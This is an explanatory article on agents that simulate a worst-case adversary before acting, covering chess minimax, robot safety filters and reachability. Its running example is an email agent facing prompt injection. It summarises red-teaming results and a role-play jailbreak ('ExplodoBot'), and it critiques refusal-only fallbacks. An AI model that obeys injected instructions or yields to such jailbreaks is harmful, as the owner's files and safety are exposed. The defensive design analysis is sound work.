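# Agents that simulate a worst-case adversary before committing to an action

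## What it means to simulate an adversary before acting

Worst-case lookahead is a way for an agent, meaning a program or robot that selects its own actions, to decide what to do next. For each possible action, the agent simulates the most harmful response an adversary could make within stated limits. It then takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Chess programs pick moves this way. Engineers have also applied the method to walking robots, where the simulated adversary shoves the robot or makes the floor slippery. It applies equally to software agents that read email and handle files for an owner.

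The adversary may be a real opponent, as in chess, but a robot's adversary is often a stand-in for everything its designers could not predict, including mistakes in the simulation itself.

### One email, two actions

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a mailbox and a file store. Such an agent might serve as an assistant that can read its owner's mail and act on it. When it receives a message requesting a file, it can forward the file immediately or confirm with the owner first. The request may be honest, or an attacker may have planted it.

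| Action | Honest request | Planted request | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward now | 10 | −200 | −200 |
| Confirm first | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The point values are illustrative. Asking the owner to confirm an honest request loses 3 points because the owner has to stop and answer. Asking about a planted request still earns 5 because the owner learns of the attack and keeps the file.

Language-model agents have a well-known weakness called prompt injection, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent calls a tool that returns outside material, such as an email, web page or document, containing an instruction that an attacker wrote. Because language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, the agent may carry out the attacker's task instead of its owner's.

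In the first case, the agent chooses by expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability. Let p be the probability that a request is planted.

Forward now: 10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

Confirm first: 7(1 − p) + 5p = 7 − 2p

Forwarding has a higher expected score than confirming when 10 − 210p is greater than 7 − 2p, where p is the probability that a request is planted. This holds when p is below 3/208, which is about 1.4%, or roughly one request in 69. If 5 requests in 1,000 are planted, an agent that always forwards scores 8,950 points and one that always confirms scores 6,990. If 30 in 1,000 are planted, the forwarding agent scores 3,700 and the confirming agent scores 6,940.

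An agent using worst-case lookahead ignores p. It compares −200 with 5 and always confirms. It loses 3 points on each honest request, which amounts to 30% of the value it could have had if no attack ever comes. Performance given up to guard against events that do not happen is called conservatism.

Ignoring p is an advantage when nobody knows p. For an email agent, p is hard to know, partly because attackers respond to what agents do. An agent with a reputation for forwarding files without asking will probably receive more planted requests than past rates suggest. But the rule also ignores most of the table. If the −200 were 4, a planted request would be barely worse than an inconvenience. The agent would still confirm, because the worst case of confirming is 5, even though forwarding would have the higher expected value at any attack rate below 75%.

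### The rule and its four parts

In symbols, the agent picks the action

a* = arg max over a in A of [ min over d in D of J( f(s, a, d) ) ]

Here s is the current situation, A is the set of actions open to the agent, and D is the set of moves open to the adversary. The function f predicts what follows, and J assigns the result a number. "Arg max" means the action that attains the maximum. For the email, A contains "forward" and "confirm", and D contains "honest" and "planted". The inner minimum is −200 for "forward" and 5 for "confirm", so the outer maximum selects "confirm". *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the same rule for robots but treats J as a cost, so the robot minimises the maximum cost.

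The order of the two operations matters. When the minimum is inside the maximum, the adversary moves second and already knows what the agent did. In rock-paper-scissors, a competent player who shows second will always win, although the payoffs are the same whoever shows first. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, made the same point about chess, where the order follows from players taking turns. In his example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

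A longer simulation repeats the pattern. To look two moves ahead for each side, Shannon's program computes a max of a min of a max of a min, working back from the last simulated positions to the present one. Each simulated line of play is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is called the horizon. After the agent acts and sees the real response, it repeats the whole calculation from the new situation.

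An agent of this kind has four working parts.

The world model is the simulator f, which predicts what follows from an action. In chess, the rules provide a perfect world model. A robot might use a physics engine, or a neural network that has learned from camera images how objects move, and either can be wrong. The nominal model is the agent's best single estimate of how the world responds, before any adversary alters it.

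The adversary selects d from a set D, which mathematical work calls the uncertainty set. A larger D gives the adversary more power and makes the agent more cautious. In the email example, D has two members. He et al. describe a fuller version for prompt injection, in which the attacker can add text to some of what the agent reads but cannot change the owner's request, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's past actions or the model's weights.

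The score J turns an outcome into a number. Shannon counted pieces, weighting a queen at 9, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1, and added small corrections for factors such as mobility. The king got 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate would dominate. Such a score misleads if the simulation stops after White captures a queen but before Black takes White's queen in return, because White appears to be far ahead. Shannon therefore proposed applying the score only in quiet positions. When safety is the only concern, the score can be the distance to the failure set, the states the agent must never enter, such as a fall, a collision or a data leak.

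The fourth part, the fallback policy, is what the agent does when a proposed action fails the check. In the email example, the agent asks the owner. Shannon's program did not need a fallback because it compared every legal move and had to play one of them. An agent needs one when another component proposes the action and the lookahead only checks it. Engineers call such a checker a safety filter. The counterpart for a language-model agent is a guardrail, which passes, holds or blocks a proposed tool call.

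Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, built a safety filter for four-legged robots that has all four parts. The world model is an off-the-shelf physics engine. The adversary is a trained program that pushes the simulated robot and distorts its physics. The score is negative if the robot falls during the rollout or fails to reach a stable stance by the end. The fallback policy is a second program, trained only to get the robot to that stance. As the robot moves, the filter simulates a match between the two programs and overrides any action after which the robot would lose. A match of limited length is enough because, once the robot reaches a stable stance, another controller can hold it there indefinitely.

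### What the adversary can stand for

The formula is the same whether d comes from a criminal or the weather, but the minimum means something different in each case.

An attacker is a person, or a person's software, trying to make the agent do harm, and attackers learn. He et al. assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and can query the agent repeatedly, rewriting the planted text after every failure. The worst case is then close to a forecast of what the attacker will do, because the attacker is searching for it. It is hard to simulate because an attacker's moves are sentences, and nobody can list them all.

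In a game such as chess, the opponent tries to bring about the agent's worst outcome within fixed rules. The possible moves are known and the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, so assuming the opponent will play the best reply is pessimistic only to the extent that real opponents make mistakes.

Simulating an adversary means treating disturbances such as wind as if an opponent chose them to make the agent fail, even though they have no aims. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) explains why an engineer might do this. If a controller must reach its target under every possible disturbance, the engineer has to model "Nature" as an active adversary that picks each disturbance to prevent it. Seo and Bajcsy give a toy example in which a simulated car drives near an obstacle and its steering reverses at random moments, so that right becomes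 left. A right turn that looks safe on the nominal model can end in the obstacle, but driving straight stays safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing.

Model error is the most abstract of these. The adversary alters the agent's world model instead of acting in the world, choosing whichever version makes the plan turn out worst. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) models climate policy this way. A planner chooses a policy, and a "malevolent player" who has seen the choice then picks the worst specification of the climate-economy model. The malevolent player incurs a penalty for departing from the planner's preferred specification, and raising the penalty makes the planner less cautious.

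In practice, a single simulated adversary can control several kinds of disturbance and error. In Nguyen and colleagues' framework, the set D from which it chooses can include wind, contact forces, manufacturing tolerances and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. They justify grouping these with a principle from game theory: a strategy that beats the worst-case opponent must beat every other one too. The principle applies to wind as well as to human opponents such as thieves, provided that the real event lies inside D and the simulation found the worst case.

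### At decision time and before release

An agent doing worst-case lookahead runs its simulation in response to a particular request. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls this kind of computation decision-time planning. It begins when a new situation arrives and ends when the agent selects one action. The alternative, background planning, uses simulated experience to improve a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) well before any given situation comes up.

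Red-teaming and adversarial training also pit an agent against an adversary, and are easy to confuse with lookahead. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the agent before release to find out which attacks work. This produces a collection of successful attacks but doesn't by itself change the agent. Adversarial training updates the agent's weights on attacks like these, so that it resists similar ones later without simulating anything. In a study of both practices by He and colleagues, a red-teaming program writes planted instructions for an agent in a sandbox, the developer keeps those that succeed, and training teaches the agent to ignore them while still finishing the owner's task.

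Red-teaming might reveal that the email agent forwards files when a message claims the owner's task is already complete. Adversarial training would make the agent less likely to fall for that claim. With worst-case lookahead, the agent would work out what would happen if it forwarded the files and an adversary had planted the message it just received.

Adversarial training needs a strong simulated adversary during training, whereas lookahead needs one when the agent is about to act. He and colleagues compared two existing red-teaming methods on a small open model. One broke the undefended agent 68.75% of the time and the other 33.39%. Yet the agent trained on the more successful method's attacks was weaker against new ones. The strongest of three new attacks broke it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on the other method's attacks. He and colleagues attribute this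 partly to repetition, because the more successful method had found one good trick and kept rewording it. Lookahead has the same problem if its simulated attacker uses only one trick, but it can draw on details of the present case that no training set contained, such as who is asking and for which file.

Simulating an adversary also takes time at every step. Sutton and Barto recommend decision-time planning mainly where fast responses are not required. A chess program may have minutes for a move, and an email agent can usually wait a few seconds, but a robot about to fall cannot wait that long. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train the adversary and the fallback policy in advance, through simulated matches, so that the robot has to run only one short rollout at each check.

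### Origins

The worst-case criterion comes from statistics. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' article *Abraham Wald* (2008) traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald proposed choosing the procedure that minimises the maximum expected loss. There is some dispute about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. When outcomes are measured as gains instead of losses, the criterion is called the maximin rule. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, made the link to games explicit by proving theorems about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then applying them to statistical decisions, with the statistician playing against nature. The statistician does not simulate the game step by step, because the decision rule is chosen before the data come in.

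Shannon supplied the lookahead, in which a chess program searches a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and searches again on its next turn. A perfect machine would follow every line of play to the end, but with about 30 legal moves per position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are roughly 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. Later methods for computing the worst case exactly start from Shannon's procedure.

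Control engineers applied the idea to physical systems. Hans Witsenhausen wrote a report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966). His later paper, *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968), considered a system subject to a disturbance of limited size. It defined the "guaranteed performance" of a control law as its maximum cost over all disturbances, and sought the law that minimizes this cost. Three years later Bertsekas and Rhodes framed the problem as a sequence of alternating moves. Nature picks the starting state, the controller acts, Nature picks a disturbance, and the last two moves repeat, for a total of 2N + 1 moves over N steps. Each side knows everything that has happened so far. Apart from the opening move, the two sides take turns as in Shannon's chess, but the controller could compute its safe regions in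 advance and store them.

Later work addressed model error. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) credits Peter Whittle with much of the theory of control under a malevolent Nature with bounded variance, which he set out in a 1990 book. It also credits the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent with developing closely related methods for economic models that their users know are approximate.

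## Deciding when to plan for the worst case and writing down the game

Anyone who builds an agent first has to decide whether it should plan for the worst case, and then has to specify the size of the disturbance and the target. The control engineers of the 1960s started with both already given.

### Arguments for and against the criterion

Worst-case planning makes most sense when a failure is irreversible. When an agent plans for the average outcome, many good outcomes can offset a bad one. That is reasonable if the bad outcome is a late reply, but not if it is a leaked file, which the owner cannot recall. Worst-case planning also suits situations where the probabilities are unreliable, either because attackers adapt, as with the email agent, or because a robot is starting work on ground where nobody has tested it.

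Nguyen and colleagues give public trust as another reason to plan for the worst case, because outsiders can hold a designer to a worst-case specification. Their robot must withstand every push of up to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, even if the push comes mid-step. They compare this with an elevator certified for loads up to 300 kg. It must carry all such loads, not just 95% of them, so any failure below the limit violates the certification.

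The most familiar objection to planning for the worst case is that it makes an agent too cautious. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) describes a car that starts down into a steep valley on dry road, hits ice near the bottom and cannot stop. Drivers could allow for this by staying a kilometre behind the car in front, but other road users would hardly tolerate that on a warm summer day.

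The criterion also ignores known frequencies. The email agent would confirm every request even if years of logs contained only one planted request in 10,000 and attackers could not learn how the agent behaves.

A less obvious objection is that the worst case depends on how much uncertainty the designer considers. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, analyze a system with two uncertain numbers. The first, p, determines how the system behaves without control, and if p is positive, small deviations grow. The second, q, determines how strongly the system responds to control. The best estimates are p = −10 and q = 20, and the designer allows each to be off by up to 17, which gives a square of possible values. Controller A keeps the system stable everywhere in that square. Controller B fails in one corner, about 0.02% of the area, so a designer planning for the worst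 case picks A.

Chen and colleagues then let p and q follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5, which puts 91% of cases inside the box. Controller A, the worst-case choice, fails in 2.3% of all cases and controller B in about 0.02%, so A is 112 times as likely to fail. A's failures occur outside the box, because A loses control only when p exceeds 10 and the designer checked p only up to 7. B can handle p up to twice q, which is 40 at the best estimate.

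The pair of controllers is hand-picked, and the failure rates are calculated from bell curves, which designers who resort to worst-case methods often don't have. But the weakness is general. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a standard class of linear controllers, any finite box of values the designer chooses leaves out some value that makes the system unstable.

### Does the caution come from the chosen set?

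Nguyen and colleagues answer the charge of over-caution by arguing that worst-case reasoning is not inherently more conservative than probabilistic reasoning. How cautious it is depends on the set of conditions a designer applies it to. Engineers call the conditions under which a system must work safely its operational design domain, or ODD. A robot that guards against events its designers care about is working as intended, but if they don't care about those events, they should remove them from the ODD.

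This deals with the icy valley fairly well, since a designer can exclude ice in July. It doesn't explain how to decide what to exclude, and one of their own examples shows how hard that is without probabilities. They note that engineers certify bridges for all earthquakes up to a given magnitude, not for 99% of them. But in the United States, that limit is itself based on a probability. According to the National Academies Press' *AASHTO Seismic Map Update*, which reviews the national bridge specifications, the design earthquake is one with a 7% chance of being exceeded in 75 years, roughly a once-in-1,000-years event. The specifications used 500 years until 2007, according to *New Seismic 1000 Year Return Period*, and the figure for buildings is 2,500. The *Update* calls the choice of return period "arbitrary" and recommends that bridge engineers consider the method adopted for building design,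 which aims for an equal probability of collapse everywhere.

Over-caution can also come from approximation, not just from the set of permitted disturbances. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier filter that computed an outer boundary around everything the disturbances could do. It overrode the robot about five times as often as the least restrictive filter possible, because its rough boundary included futures that no permitted disturbance could produce.

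So the argument holds when the calculation is exact and someone has already justified the set. For a real agent, much of the problem becomes choosing the set. That is still some progress, because people can read and dispute a written limit of 50 newtons.

Aircraft regulators use both criteria together. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells manufacturers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Manufacturers assess combinations of failures by probability, and any catastrophic condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The guidance excludes sabotage from its definition of an external event, so these probabilities don't cover an adversary who chooses when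 to strike.

An email agent could similarly plan for the worst case before sending files outside the company and use expected value when sorting newsletters. Designers can also choose risk measures between the average and the worst case.

### Failure, and what the adversary controls

The designer next has to define failure, preferably by the state of the world rather than by the agent's text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) does this for a shopping agent with a budget. The failure set contains every cart that costs more than the budget, and the budget minus the cart total measures how far the agent is from failure. A guardrail that looks for alarming language would miss an over-budget cart, because each purchase reads as harmless.

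Physical failures need the same treatment. Nguyen and colleagues count it as a fall when any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground. They turn this into a numerical margin by tracking the heights of the four knees and the eight corners of a box around the torso. The margin becomes negative if a corner drops below 10 cm or a knee below 5 cm.

The list of failures can stay short because the simulation finds the states that inevitably lead to them. A car ten metres from a wall at full speed, for example, has not crashed yet but cannot stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. In its example from conversation, an AI should specify a microwave-safe bowl before anything has gone wrong.

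The designer must also list what the adversary can change. The examples below are illustrative.

| Adversary controls | Car | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Road friction | A send command that runs twice |
| Observations | An error in measured distance | A forged sender name |
| Other agents | The driver ahead | A colleague's assistant asking for a file |
| Tool outputs | A wrong speed limit from a map service | Instructions planted in a web page |

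Each added row multiplies the combinations, and the joint worst case soon becomes as extreme as the icy valley. Nguyen and colleagues keep their ODD small. The adversary may apply one force of up to 50 newtons, in any direction and anywhere on the torso. The ground is flat, and the robot starts from a low four-legged stance. They suggest covering moderate sensing errors by enlarging the failure set and the range of disturbances. A failed sensor or a hidden obstacle may need a different filter that tracks what the robot does not know.

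### Who moves last

The email agent can show how much the order of moves is worth. Suppose it has time for only one check. It can verify the sender or scan the attachment, and an attacker can forge the sender or plant instructions in the attachment. The agent's scores, again illustrative, are:

| | Forged sender | Planted attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Verify sender | 5 | −20 |
| Scan attachment | −10 | 5 |

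If the agent commits first and the attacker sees its choice, verifying the sender leads to −20 and scanning the attachment leads to −10. The agent scans and gets −10. If the attacker commits first and the agent sees the attack, the agent picks the matching check and gets 5. The change of order is worth 15 points. In general,

max over a of [ min over d of J(a, d) ] ≤ min over d of [ max over a of J(a, d) ]

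where J(a, d) is again the agent's score. Moving last with full sight of the other side's choice never hurts.

If neither side sees the other's choice, the value lies in between. The agent can verify the sender with probability 3/8 and scan the attachment with probability 5/8, which gives it an average score of about −4.4 against either attack. This works only if the attacker cannot find out which check the agent picked.

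Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, study jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a language model to break its safety rules. The attacker moves last in each round, reading the model's reply before writing the next prompt. In their example, a user asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot. A refusal ends the attempt. Changing the subject to a safety tip does no immediate harm either, but it keeps the conversation open for the attacker to ask how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. If the model were judging only its current reply, refusing and changing the subject would be equally good choices.

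When designers are unsure which side will see the other's move, they should let the simulated adversary move last, because an action that survives an adversary who saw it also survives one who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues write their game this way, with the disturbance responding to the robot's current action. This order makes the agent somewhat more cautious.

The simulated agent must be able to react too. If it must commit to its whole plan in advance and the adversary sees that plan, many safe actions will look dangerous, because a real agent would change its plan along the way.

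### When the simulation may stop

A simulation covers a finite horizon, so a test that checks only whether the agent avoided failure within that horizon (an avoid-only test) misses any failure that comes just afterwards.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped truck 50 m ahead. The adversary controls the road surface and can limit the car's maximum deceleration to any value between 5 and 8 m/s². The driving program's plan is to keep the same speed for one more second, after which the fallback policy brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop but will have only 30 m left.

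A filter with a two-second horizon still approves the action, because the simulated car is 12.5 m short of the truck when the simulation ends. But the car is moving at 15 m/s at that point, and one second later it hits the truck at 10 m/s.

The reach-avoid condition closes this gap. The simulated agent must reach a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, and it must not fail on the way. Nguyen and colleagues score a rollout as

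J = max over τ ≤ H of [ min{ ℓ(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s) } ]

Here H is the horizon and x_τ is the state at time τ. The failure margin g is negative inside the failure set, and the target margin ℓ is zero or more inside the target set, which contains the safe resting states. For each time τ, the formula takes the smaller of ℓ at τ and the lowest value of g up to τ. J is the largest of these results over all τ, so it is zero or more only if the agent reached the target without failing first. The agent chooses actions to make J large, and the adversary chooses disturbances to make it small.

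For the car, g is the gap to the truck in metres, and ℓ is 0.1 minus the speed in m/s, so a car moving at 0.1 m/s or less counts as stopped. If the truck is 70 m away, the car cruises for one second, brakes for four and stops with 10 m to spare. At τ = 5 the two margins are 0.1 and 10, so J = 0.1 and the action passes. If the truck is 50 m away, the car would reach it 10 m before it could stop, so no moment satisfies both conditions.

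| Truck's distance | Worst-case result | Avoid-only, 2 s | Reach-avoid, 2 s | Reach-avoid, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | Stops in time | Pass | Reject | Pass |
| 50 m | Collision | Pass | Reject | Reject |

With a short horizon, the avoid-only filter errs by allowing an action that leads to a crash, while the reach-avoid filter errs by blocking a safe action. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the second error because designers rarely know in advance how long a horizon they need. In their simulations, the reach-avoid filter prevented every fall even with a horizon of ten steps, whereas the avoid-only filter at short horizons did worse than no filter.

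On a dry road with braking at 8 m/s², the car needs only 25 m to stop, so keeping its speed from 50 m away would be safe. Whether the filter should reject that action depends on whether the designer included wet roads in the ODD.

### What the fallback policy must be able to do

The reach-avoid condition is only as good as the fallback policy used in the rollout. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for this policy. It must keep the system in the resting set once the system is there. It must also bring the system into that set from every state in some region around it, within a fixed time and without failing on the way. The paper's definitions contain no adversary, so for worst-case lookahead both requirements must hold against every move the adversary may make. Stopping in a fast lane does not meet them if the adversary controls the traffic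 behind the car, but pulling over might.

Nguyen and colleagues look for resting states that simple controllers can already hold, like their robot's stable stance. A larger set of resting states makes filtering easier because more rollouts reach it quickly. They also advise including the agent's starting conditions in the set, so that the first check is not bound to fail.

The filter must switch to the fallback policy early enough for it to work. Pandya and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation where a language model steered a car past obstacles. One guardrail had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a recovery policy to it barely raised the share of safe arrivals, because by the time the guardrail reacted, the car often could no longer avoid a crash. Their own guardrail, which jointly learned to detect danger and recover from it, had the highest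 success rate of those they compared.

A filter can also switch to its fallback policy too readily. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide from a faster obstacle that filled the corridor. One filter checked whether the robot could continue for a tenth of a second and then retreat safely to the pocket. With this filter, the robot's own controller ran 55.3% of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. Another filter checked many switching times, up to ten seconds ahead. The controller then ran 87.5% of the time, and the robot got through. The difference came from the switching rule, since the obstacle and the fallback policy were the same. Redrawing the ODD would not remove this source of caution either. Switching later would be harder to approve if an adversary could vary the obstacle's speed.

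### Where a software agent can safely stop

A robot can stand still and a car can pull over as a safe fallback. A language-model agent's usual fallback is to refuse, which is often a poor option. Han and Zhu's scoring doesn't capture this problem. A blocked conversation earns the defender 0, the same as a safe one, so a model that blocked everyone would get a perfect score.

Pandya and colleagues found a similar distortion in their driving tests. A guardrail that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. The failure rate was low because the guardrail ended the simulation whenever danger appeared, an option that a moving car does not have.

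Their shopping test shows that a software agent can fail by doing nothing. The agent starts with a cart over its $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. If it refuses to act, the purchase goes through and the agent has failed. The resting state is a cart under budget, which the agent must remove items to reach. Their guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model on which they had built the guardrail succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

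For the email agent, holding a message and asking the owner is a good resting state as long as nothing gets worse during the wait. If the file is a court document due at five o'clock, waiting is safe only until then. An attacker might also send suspicious messages to make the agent hold everything. The designer can add the clock to the simulated state and the missed deadline to the failure set. The fallback policy then needs a way to meet the deadline, such as sending the file to an address the owner approved that morning. An agent halfway through moving records between two databases has a similar problem, and its resting state is probably one where it has either completed or reversed the move.

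Sometimes the agent can't reach any such state. In that case, the lookahead should have rejected an earlier step, perhaps the one where the agent accepted the task without an approved address. If it didn't, every remaining action may have the same worst case, and the agent will need probabilities to choose among them.

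## Computing the worst case exactly

After the designer writes down the game, the agent solves it by finding the adversary's best response to each action. In the email examples, the agent only had to find the lowest number in each row. This gets harder when the game lasts several moves or a disturbance can take any value in a range, because the agent can no longer try every case.

The methods below either find the true worst case or prove a limit on how bad it can be, but only for the world model and adversary that the designer specified. If the model omits a hazard such as ice, the result does not account for it.

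### Game trees

Suppose an agent has 5 possible actions, the adversary has 10 possible responses, and the agent looks 4 rounds ahead. Each round multiplies the number of possible positions by 50, so there are 50^4, or 6.25 million, final positions. Minimax, the procedure Shannon used for chess, scores all of them before working back to the present move. If the simulator needs a millisecond per final position, one decision takes about 1 hour and 45 minutes.

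Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's first move guarantees +1. If the first reply the program scores for the second move leaves White with −7, it can drop that move without scoring the other two replies, because they cannot raise the move's worst case. If the first reply it scores for the third move also rules that move out, the program scores five positions instead of nine. The method is named for two values it updates during the search: alpha, the score the agent can already guarantee, and beta, the score the adversary can already hold it to. The program abandons a branch once the branch's value cannot fall between them.

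The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. The worst order saves nothing. With perfect order, the program needs only enough lines of play to prove that the agent can guarantee a certain score and no more. To prove that the agent can get at least that score, the program tests one good action at each of the agent's turns against every reply, which takes 10^4 lines. To prove that the agent cannot get more, it tests one good reply at each of the adversary's turns against every action, which takes 5^4 lines. One line belongs to both proofs, so the total is 10,000 + 625 − 1 = 10,624. At a millisecond per line, the decision takes about 11 seconds.

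Nobody knows the perfect move order in advance, but good programs come close. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. They measured how often the first move tried was good enough to end the search in positions where one good move could do so. Where the programs had searched deeply, this happened more than 90–95% of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where most of the positions are, the rate was roughly 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello.

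The programs got these rates partly by searching to a shallow depth first and using the best moves from that search to order the moves in the next, deeper one. They also stored positions they had already scored, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. In chess, at a depth of nine single moves, recognising repeats made the minimal tree about four times smaller. However, the programs' developers had tuned them carefully, and the designer of an email agent has no comparable experience of which attacks to try first.

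Even with perfect ordering, looking 8 rounds ahead instead of 4 raises the minimum number of final positions to check from 10,624 to about 100 million. Tree search also needs a list of moves, but a shove can have any strength and direction, and a planted message can have any wording. A designer can pick a sample of shoves or messages, but then the search finds only the worst case in that sample, and a real attacker may use something else.

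### Plans that react to disturbances

Control engineers have to handle disturbances that vary continuously. In model predictive control, a controller plans a sequence of inputs over the horizon, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. The min-max version chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over all permitted disturbances.

A one-line system shows what such a plan should contain:

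x′ = x + u + d, with d between −1 and 1

Here x is a robot's distance in metres from where it should be, u is the controller's input, d is the disturbance and x′ is the distance one step later. Suppose the robot starts at zero and the controller fixes five inputs in advance. The adversary can push the same way every time, which leaves an error of up to 5 m after five steps. If the controller instead follows the rule u = −x, it moves the robot back by the current error at each step. Then x′ = d, and the error never exceeds 1 m.

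The disturbance is equally strong in both cases. But with walls 3 m away on both sides, no fixed five-step plan is safe, because the robot's possible positions after five steps span 10 m and the walls are only 6 m apart. If the controller plans to react, all the possible positions lie between the walls. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) gives this kind of problem as the reason to search over rules for reacting instead of fixed sequences of inputs.

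In 1998, Pierre Scokaert and David Mayne published a min-max controller that plans its reactions to disturbances. The difficulty is the number of disturbance sequences it must prepare for. When the system is linear and the cost function is convex (bowl-shaped), the controller needs to consider only the extreme disturbances, −1 and 1 in the example. That makes 32 sequences over five steps and about a million over twenty. If the disturbance has three independent components, each step has 8 extremes, and five steps give 32,768 sequences. *Parallelized Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes most proposed min-max algorithms as too computationally demanding to be practical for this reason.

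Tube control, which Mayne and colleagues set out in a 2005 paper, avoids the explosion by choosing the reaction rule beforehand. The controller plans a path z, with inputs v, for the nominal model, which has no disturbance. As the real system moves, the controller applies

u = v + K(x − z)

where K sets how strongly it corrects a departure from the path. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses the same formula. With K = −1 in the example, the real position is never more than 1 m from the planned one, so it stays inside a "tube" of that radius. With a gentler K of −0.5, the radius is 2 m.

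The planner can then solve an ordinary planning problem without modelling the adversary. It keeps the planned path 1 m further from each wall than it otherwise would and reserves one unit of the input's range for corrections. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, show that this approach works for linear systems even if the controller has only noisy, partial measurements. Their optimisation problem at each step is no more complex than one for a system with no disturbances and a fully measured state.

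Tube control guarantees a limit on the error, but its plan may not be the best one, because a different way of reacting might have allowed a less cautious path. The engineer also has to calculate the tube's radius. That takes one line of algebra here, but according to *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins* (2025), tube methods typically assume a linear model or one with a known limit on how sharply its output can change, which makes them hard to apply to complex systems.

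The disturbance d can also include errors in the model. The 2022 paper on uncertainty cancellation describes existing methods that add the unknown part of the dynamics to the noise and treat the sum as one bounded disturbance. This is safe, but if the model is poor in one region, the controller has to be equally conservative everywhere.

### Computing the unsafe region in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability computes, for every state at once, whether the adversary can force a failure, whereas a predictive controller plans from its current state. The method is named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of continuous-time games.

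The calculation starts with a margin ℓ(x), the distance from state x to the failure set, which is zero or negative inside the set. It then works backwards in time:

V₀(x) = ℓ(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of [ min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin the agent will have over the next k steps if both sides play as well as possible. If it is zero or less, the adversary can force a failure within k steps, whatever the agent does. As the time steps shrink towards zero, the recursion turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

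∂V/∂t + max over u of [ min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) ] = 0

where f is now the rate at which the state changes and ∇V measures how the margin varies with each state variable. Their product is the speed at which the margin grows or shrinks. The agent picks u to increase it, and the adversary, who sees u, picks d to reduce it. A solver starts from V = ℓ at time zero, runs backwards and never lets V rise, so that a state it has marked as lost stays lost.

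For the car approaching a stopped truck, the unsafe region has a simple formula. If the adversary can limit braking to 5 m/s², the region contains every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is less than the speed squared divided by 10. The smallest safe gap is therefore 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. A safety filter only has to check whether a proposed action would take the car into the unsafe region.

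Most systems have no such formula, so a computer divides the range of each state variable into cells and stores V on the resulting grid. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports that the calculation has typically taken minutes to hours. Engineers therefore ran it before a mission, and the robot kept using the stored answer even if the wind or the obstacles had changed.

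Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card and is fast enough to recompute the region while the robot moves. In one test, they used a standard problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another. The problem has three state variables (two for relative position and one for relative heading), and the solver took 9 milliseconds with 51 cells per variable.

| State variables | Cells, at 51 per variable | Memory for one copy of V | Solving time |
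|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133,000 | 0.5 MB | 9 ms |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB | 0.22 s |
| 5 | 345 million | 1.4 GB | about 11 s |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 GB | about 10 min |

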